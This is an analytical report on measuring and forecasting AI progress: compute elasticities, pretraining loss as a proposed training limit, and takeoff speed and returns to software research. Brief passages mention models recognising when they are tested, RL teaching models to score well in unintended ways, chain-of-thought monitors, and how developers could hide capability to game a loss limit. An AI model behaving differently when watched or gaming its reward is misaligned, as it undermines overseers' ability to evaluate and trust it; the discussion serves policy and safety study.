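The recent trend suggests that more than b has changed. With an elasticity of 0.45, a horizon that grows 10- to 17-fold a year requires compute and algorithms together to improve by a factor of 170 to 500 a year. If compute grew fourfold, algorithms would have to improve at least 40-fold. It's more plausible that an elasticity estimated from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 does not apply to newer models, whose developers rely much more on reinforcement learning (RL).

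Because of reinforcement learning (RL), two models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. RL also makes it less clear what to count as compute. Epoch AI estimates that RL used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, and between a tenth as much and an equal amount for Grok 4. When RL is a small share of total compute, a developer can multiply it many times while barely raising the total, which makes the return on total compute look very large. This can't continue once RL takes up a large share of the total.

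Companies can also use more compute after training, by letting the model produce more text before it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examines how much this *inference scaling* improves performance. OpenAI had published charts in which accuracy rose in a straight line as compute increased, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Another team had obtained similar lines simply by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best solution.

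On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that most people find easy, the best score rose from 32 per cent for o1 to 88 per cent for o3 within months. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Forethought estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so the extra spending produced the result roughly five years earlier than ordinary progress would have.

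A model's capabilities depend partly on how much its user spends to run it, which a single elasticity of capability with respect to training compute doesn't capture. METR sets this for its own tests by limiting how much text a model may produce in each attempt, and a different limit could give different time horizons.

### Breaks in the trend

If the elasticity and the growth of compute and algorithms were all steady, capability would rise in a straight line on Epoch AI's index. Epoch took the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two lines, with a break on 8 April 2024, fitted better than one. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year before the break to 15.5 after it. When Epoch repeated the calculation on resampled data, the later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines still fitted better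 than one in 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, depending on the criterion.

Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month, but when they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The later analyses give more reason to believe in the break. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks.

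Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train with more reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Their higher start may explain why the break seems to come several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Epoch's earlier method required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump would have made the break appear earlier than it was.

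The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that RL training has not concentrated on. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL works best. The return on compute may have risen much less in other kinds of work.

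A break in the industry's best scores may not match a break at any one company, because Epoch's line follows whichever company is ahead. Companies adopted RL at different times, so each may have sped up at a different time. The clearest evidence of a separate date comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as since March 2024, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the change probably came from AI speeding up its own research.

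The industry's public scores do not show the same doubling. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier. That is almost exactly the rate of 15 points a year that Epoch had already measured.

Outsiders cannot easily check the Anthropic result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with different selections of models. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, fits about as well as a doubling. The post also quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If METR is right, a given increase in compute came with more capability than before, at least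 at Anthropic.

### How the elasticity performs on the five tests

The elasticity has no common definition, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure capability or compute. Capability may mean reducible loss, a time horizon or an index, and compute may or may not include what is used for RL and inference. Researchers can convert between some of these measures, as Ho and colleagues did, so agreement is possible. ECS also has several definitions, but all of them give the response in degrees.

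This parameter does a little better on independent evidence. METR and Epoch AI measure capability in different ways and get broadly similar trends. However, both rely heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can score, and dprkay suggests that benchmark writers react to the models while developers train models with the benchmarks in mind. The elasticity estimates come from a few families of open models, mostly Llama. Leading companies could produce better estimates by training the same design at many sizes, but they rarely publish enough for others to do the calculation.

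The elasticity of capability with respect to compute is less constant than its counterpart in climate science. The feedback parameter varies with the pattern of warming, but a doubling of carbon dioxide has much the same effect in 1990 as in 2026. The elasticity is about as steady within one family of models, so it is a reasonable structural parameter for a fixed way of training. But developers change how they train within a year or two, specifically to get more from their compute.

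The elasticity is attractive mainly because it links what people control to what they care about. Companies and governments can control compute, but time horizons and index scores predict performance on well-specified tasks much better than they predict good judgement or useful work, and they predict harm even less well.

An elasticity could still be useful to several groups. Whitfill and colleagues built a web application in which anyone can enter a projection of compute, in operations or dollars, and get a projection of the time horizon, much as climate researchers use simple models built around ECS. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, the application projects a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. But their model assumes that compute, rather than researchers or AI systems, limits the discovery of better algorithms, and METR's findings at Anthropic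 cast doubt on that. If the assumption is wrong, a government that used the forecast to estimate how long a compute cap would delay dangerous AI could overestimate the delay by years.

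## Pretraining loss as a shared measure and a limit

A forecaster who uses the compute-to-capability elasticity also has to know how quickly algorithms are improving. Pretraining loss avoids that problem because it falls whether the developer used more compute or used the same amount more efficiently. Researchers measure it on the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning (RL).

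Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A training compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped them, but a limit on loss could have.

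### Calculating loss and perplexity

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss, the average of the negative logarithms, is

L = −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.1) ÷ 3 = (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.07

The perplexity, e^L, is about 2.9, so the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Most of the loss comes from the one token to which it gave a low probability. If that probability had been 0.001, the perplexity would have been almost 14, and if it had been zero, the perplexity would have been infinite.

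OpenAI publishes "log-perplexity", which equals the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this number measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can complete a task. He finds it fascinating that the two abilities are still so closely correlated.

### Pachocki's case for prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. A computer can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit per token. Pachocki argues that most of the seemingly different techniques AI developers use harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a vast amount of data.

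Computer code shows why prediction might require intelligence. A model can often predict the next bracket from syntax alone, but to predict how a programmer will fix a bug, it needs to work out what the program is supposed to do. If Pachocki is right, lower loss indicates greater general ability even before anyone knows which tasks to test. He adds that the measure would work no matter how much of the research AI did.

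OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki published results for 13 models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1 across these three models, which looks small compared with the change in what they could do.

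Loss also fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 it had fallen a long way.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested. He therefore proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning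 a model writes before it answers.

Loss is the leading measurement in this proposal, but Pachocki does not suggest using it alone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff responded to early criticism by saying they were not yet making a specific proposal. Many objections are to a simpler rule that would limit only loss.

### Four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges

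*Comparison across companies.* Developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower. Suppose one model divides a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.9 per token, while another divides it into 375 tokens and has a loss of 0.7 per token. The second model is the worse predictor despite its lower loss per token, because its total loss over the file is 262.5, against 225 for the first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for the difference in tokenization.

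That correction doesn't help if the companies use different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. A common test set would solve the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

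*Distance from actionable tests.* A security team cannot tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model could break into a bank. Pachocki admits he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them today.

RL makes models more capable without changing the base model's loss. So does letting a model reason at length before it answers, which Pachocki says does not reduce its perplexity.

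Some loss is unavoidable, but nobody knows how much. The published fall in loss on OpenAI's code, from 0.91 to 0.76, is consistent with an unavoidable minimum, or floor, of either 0.5 or 0.7. The fall removed 37 per cent of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.5, but 71 per cent if it is 0.7, in which case developers would have little left to gain from predicting that code better.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

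In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Their fit leaves out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speedup at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Any speedup is surprising, because scaling laws imply that each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Loss should therefore fall more slowly over time unless compute or algorithms improve faster.

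AI may have started to speed up pretraining research. This explanation would matter most for safety, because better models would then help produce even better ones. METR has concluded that AI probably caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute. But a forecast about 2027 does little to explain a change that began in February 2026.

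A second explanation does not depend on help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession with computing capacity it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

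Anthropic's figures give some support to both explanations. In an update described by Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would explain the sharp break in its trend, but not why Anthropic sped up as well. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, since a backlog would run out and feedback from AI research would not. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

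The acceleration might also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Ord notes that developers have put more emphasis on code in recent models, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the chart does not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss may look too high, because the new tokeniser's longer tokens are harder to predict. The curve before 2026 would then look flatter than it should.

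Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides one test of the concern about code. He measured the loss of 19 models whose weights anyone can download on web pages, code and miscellaneous text published after their training data ended. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to his conclusions. OpenAI's models could still be different, but low loss is unlikely to be purely an artefact, because the models with the lowest loss also began to solve open mathematical problems.

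On 5 December METR researchers addressed why the broad capability indexes had not sped up too, as they should have if OpenAI's base models were improving so much faster. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own had a break in trend at the corresponding time. According to Techkoll, the researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance when they reason before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between improvements in that skill and in loss has varied among OpenAI's models.

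On this account, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly by reasoning better before 2026 and mainly by predicting better since, while the indexes rose steadily throughout. The researchers published the idea as a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The idea explains why the indexes did not follow the loss, but not why the loss fell faster.

### Kaplan's evidence that loss misses capability

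Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December with its own loss curve and scores on an internal capability index. The index's scale seems to match Epoch AI's, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on both. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects the figures that Kaplan used to compare loss with capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
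| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes largely from RL. GPT-4.5 is a stronger counterexample, because ranking by loss places it above o3 even though it scored 12 points lower. Its loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, which is more than a year of progress at the rate METR measured before 2026. A regulator using that ranking would have watched the less capable model more closely.

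The same table also has evidence for loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points more, and neither was a reasoning model. Loss seems to be a good guide to capability when developers treat their models similarly after pretraining. This fits Kaplan's praise of loss as a research tool, since a developer who knows what RL will add can predict the final result from the base model.

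Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change the measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. And if the limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into RL, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". RL rewards results, so a model can learn to score well in ways its developers did not intend, whereas pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue text as people would have written it. Shifting effort to RL might therefore produce models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

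How much more dangerous this would be is uncertain. Kaplan says that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no solid science of alignment yet. He still wants developers to share loss, along with other measures, including one of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Gaming a limit on loss

To get around a limit on loss, a company would have to make its model look worse than it is, whereas gaming a benchmark makes a model look better. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

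A less drastic trick would also work, such as having the model always reserve a tenth of its probability for a symbol that never occurs. This shrinks its other probabilities by a tenth and raises its loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a true loss of 0.70 would appear as 0.805. The model would be just as useful, because it would still rank the real tokens in the same order, but its improvement on GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would look half as large.

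Auditors could easily detect either trick by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Harder cases arise when a company has a legitimate reason for a change that also affects the measurement. It might train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, which would make it unclear what next-token loss meant for that model. Some training data might also worsen the loss in a way that extra training could not easily undo.

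Commentators disagree about how serious this is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial. They may both be right, because they have different standards in mind. Loss is a precise quantity that an auditor can recalculate, unlike a company's written argument that its model is safe. But recalculating it only helps if the auditor has the model and can inspect how the company trained it.

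### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple rule under which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this rule would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing AI.

Their main concern, apart from gaming, is unused algorithmic progress. A company that cannot train a better model can still look for better training methods, and has a strong incentive to if it expects the limit to be lifted. Someone might leak or steal the methods, or the company could apply them all at once if it broke the rule or the limit ended. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, a year of stored progress could lower the loss by as much as 0.156, slightly more than the fall from GPT-4 to the model that began to produce new mathematics.

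They also doubt that the limit would hold back the most important development. Existing base models may already be good enough for companies to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That AI could then probably build more intelligent systems despite the limit on perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the rule, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki did not arrange for. They have an answer to each of the main objections:

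- Stored progress does harm only if the later jump costs more than the delay was worth. Governments might also keep the limit or lift it gradually, so the jump might never come. Nearly every other way of slowing AI has a similar problem. If companies must move compute away from research, for example, they can later move it back.
- Outsiders would probably notice blatant gaming, and the people in charge of the standard could then amend it.
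- The rule is incomplete because it ignores RL, but that is a reason to add further limits. It would do harm only if it took the place of better rules, and they think a first real standard is more likely to make later ones easier.

The last answer is the weakest because it depends on how governments and companies would behave. If they treated a limit on loss as sufficient, they might never add one on RL. The answer also does not fully address Kaplan's worry that a limit on loss would push companies towards more RL. An incomplete rule could therefore make matters worse, even if no better rule was available.

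The first answer is stronger. If models stop improving for a year, researchers have that year to develop monitoring tools, even if a sudden jump follows. However, the time is useful only if they can tell when it is safe to continue, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence of when it is. Larsen and colleagues would like the rule much better if it also restricted research into pretraining algorithms, because this restriction would make the jump smaller. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or, failing that, require a delay before companies use new models.

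The unknown floor and the distance from practical tests make it hard to decide when to apply a limit. Neither problem worries Larsen and colleagues much, because they think it is already time to apply one. Someone who wants to slow down only when a particular danger is close would need to take both problems more seriously.

### What a given loss predicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart particular abilities would appear. Labels such as "expert-level cybersecurity" were added to the chart afterwards. Before GPT-4, a forecaster with a good scaling law might have predicted a loss of 0.91 quite accurately without knowing what a model with that loss could do. Pachocki's statement about the window from 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't answer the objection, because he predicts that important abilities will appear but not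 which ones.

Research on language models supports a more limited use of loss. Researchers have found a correlation of about −0.95 between compression and average benchmark scores across models with different sizes, tokenisers and training data. In another comparison, perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. But researchers have been much less successful at predicting when a specific ability will emerge.

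Average loss can hide rare but important improvements. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a proof, and a better model raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls by 6.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0006, which would hardly show on a chart even though the model has learned to find the step. Real improvements may occur across many tokens at once, but there is no guarantee that the most dangerous ones will.

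Ivanov estimated how quickly capability changes when loss stays the same. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. Overall, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of their progress (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

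If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would be, because companies under a limit would move people and compute from pretraining into RL, which might accelerate progress at a fixed loss. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took about a year, which is three times the rate he found. Companies may not be able to repeat that gain, since it came from the first large-scale use of RL for reasoning, but a limit on loss could have missed a gain of that size. Halving the rate would still be useful, since a dangerous ability 15 points away on the index would arrive in about two years instead of one.

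### Loss on the five tests

Loss does well on *common definition*, once developers agree on a text and measure loss per character. Its formula requires much less judgement than a time horizon or a capability index does. OpenAI and Anthropic currently meet neither condition. An agreement would also have to cover models trained to do something other than predict the next token.

Researchers can measure loss directly, so they don't need three ways to estimate it. To meet the test of *independent evidence*, they need independent evidence that a lower loss means greater danger. Ivanov used three kinds of text, which makes it less likely that the relationship depends on one test set, but all of his capability scores come from the same index. OpenAI, which had trained the models, chose its labels after the fact.

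Pretraining loss can serve as a shared measure even though it changes, as the concentration of carbon dioxide does, but the relationship between loss and capability would have to remain steady. GPT-4o and o3 show that this relationship changes.

In one respect, loss has a better *link* than compute to what people control, because it reflects improvements in algorithms. But its link to what people care about is weak. Governments could use equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) to translate a limit of 2 °C, roughly, into a concentration of carbon dioxide. No equivalent formula converts an acceptable risk of catastrophe into a loss of 0.75 or 0.70, so anyone who sets a limit on loss has to choose a value without knowing which abilities models would gain below it.

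Loss is already useful to different groups within AI. Pretraining teams can use it to compare methods, METR to look for changes in the pace of research, and forecasters to check whether companies are speeding up. Regulators could use it if companies gave auditors access to their models. It would be much harder to use in public debate. People have an idea of what two degrees of warming means, but they would learn almost nothing from a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 unless someone also explained what the new model can do.

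## Takeoff speed and the feedback behind it

The time a government will have once AI begins to do a large share of human work depends on takeoff speed, and the government cannot work it out from pretraining loss. Forecasters disagree about takeoff speed partly because they measure it between different levels of ability or economic effect.

### Three definitions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, describes a "crossover" between the two levels, after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from AI itself.

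Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output instead. Under it, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be far outside ordinary experience, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than two decades.

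Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough compute for AI to replace everyone who does those tasks. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary, but he thinks a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and that by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

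If businesses were slow to adopt AI until 2039 and then adopted it all at once, the definitions of takeoff speed could diverge widely.

| Start of year | Tasks AI could readily automate | World output (2030 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 per cent | 100 |
| 2035 | 50 per cent | 116 |
| 2039 | 90 per cent | 130 |
| 2040 | 100 per cent | 300 |

Suppose that AI reaches human level in 2040 and far exceeds it three months later. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate. By Davidson's definition it lasts ten years, which is longer than in over 80 per cent of his simulations. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output in this scenario grows by only 12 per cent in the four years before 2039 and then more than doubles in one year.

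A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, makes a similar point about AI that improves gradually but has little economic effect until late. A commenter on LessWrong replied that whether the takeoff counts as slow depends on how quickly AI's output grows. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year and AI's output triples annually. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces 100, and takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1, so the total had already almost doubled. If people's output also grew slightly, that doubling would be complete and the takeoff would be slow on Christiano's test. If AI's output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin at a total of 112.5. The total would have risen by only an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

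The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". Bostrom defines takeoff in terms of capabilities, and Christiano in terms of impact. Davidson's definition falls between the two because it counts work that AI could take over, whether or not people let it.

### Davidson's model

Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a changing speed. The distance is how many times more *effective compute* it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do 20 per cent of them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible. The evidence was limited, with the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggesting a factor of about 100,000 and the relationship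 between brain size and intelligence suggesting about 100.

He then estimated how fast developers would cover that distance. If they relied only on more spending, better chips and human research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, and takeoff would last about eight years. A more careful version with additional bottlenecks gave 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and the wider economy reduced this to five years. In the model, when AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output. With unlimited AI labour, output could rise eightfold before the tasks that only people can do prevented further growth.

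Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. The median takeoff took 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Takeoff tended to be faster when human-level AI was easier to build, because the distance was shorter and companies could still increase the share of the world's chips they used for training. He also expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than a year, because AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

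### Why progress speeds up or slows down

Whether AI research can keep accelerating without more compute depends largely on a structural parameter, r, the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency, A, is the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of compute. Economists model its growth with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

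growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

- E is the research effort at a given moment.
- λ measures how much additional effort speeds up research. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better.
- θ is a constant.

The returns r are λ ÷ β. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. Research effort is then c × A, because more efficient software allows the same chips to do more research. Putting this into the equation gives

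growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. In this model, more compute makes progress faster at every stage but does not change whether it accelerates.

If r = 1.25 and no work is duplicated (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, so each doubling takes 1.74 times as much new research as the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87 times as long. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months.

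With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 14.3, 17.0 and 20.2 months.

The same calculation gives the time that software needs to improve a thousandfold or a millionfold, if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Thousandfold improvement | Millionfold improvement |
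|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 years | 164 years |
| 0.9 | 14 years | 46 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 7.7 years | 11.7 years |
| 1.25 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. At r = 1.25, software would become infinitely efficient after 7.7 years. No real technology can do that, so the model must fail before then.

### The likeness to climate feedbacks

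Near the threshold, a small error in r produces a large error in the forecast, much as a small error in the feedback fraction f does in the climate gain formula. The model reaches infinity after about 16 years with r at 1.1, and after about 31 years with r at 1.05. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly doubles the time, just as halving 1 − f doubles the warming.

However, the two sets of climate models that Roe and Baker quoted had f values of 0.62 and 0.70, well below 1. Scientists were arguing about how much the planet would warm before it settled, and runaway warming was not a likely outcome. Estimates of r, by contrast, fall on both sides of 1, so an error can turn a forecast of slowing progress into one of acceleration. Even when r is below 1, software keeps improving rather than settling at a fixed level, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

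The threshold also matters less in the short run than the word "explosion" suggests. Suppose r is only 0.5, people alone would need a year for the next doubling of software efficiency, and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. That doubling then takes 1.2 months, and the next three take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. Software becomes 16 times as efficient in a year and a half before progress falls below its old pace. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, but a forecaster who knew r and not the size of the initial jump could fail to predict it.

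### Estimates of the returns

Computer chess provides the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent savings of computing time and used the number of tests as the measure of research input. It estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, there is about a one in eight chance that r for chess is above 1.

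Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly so, and each estimate relied on a single average growth rate for efficiency. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to chess. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32, which suggests that software research is unusually productive.

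Ho and Whitfill extended the estimates to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With published papers as the research input, their central estimate of r was higher for language models than for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Its 90 per cent range was entirely above 1, though the uncertainty was very large. But a count of papers on language leaves out the ideas that language models borrow from other fields, such as computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, staff by about 2.3, and software efficiency by about 3. Weighting compute at two-thirds of the research input gives an r of about 0.96.

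Davidson had used 1.25 in 2023, based on what he called a shaky estimate of research spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats AI researchers as interchangeable, as if enough first-year computer science students could match the best researcher in the field. His model has two kinds of returns: *efficiency returns*, which measure how fast research increases the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies, and *capability returns*, which measure how fast research raises the ceiling set by tasks that AI cannot do at all.

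Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. Capability progress raises this limit, but without efficiency progress there is too little AI labour to approach it. Acceleration lasts only if the returns to both kinds of progress are above 1.

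| Estimate | Measure of research input | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Staff and compute at OpenAI | about 0.96 |
| Davidson, AI software | Research spending | 1.25 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Growth of research inputs | 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45–2.52) |
| Tadepalli, capability | Growth of research inputs | 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60–8.22) |

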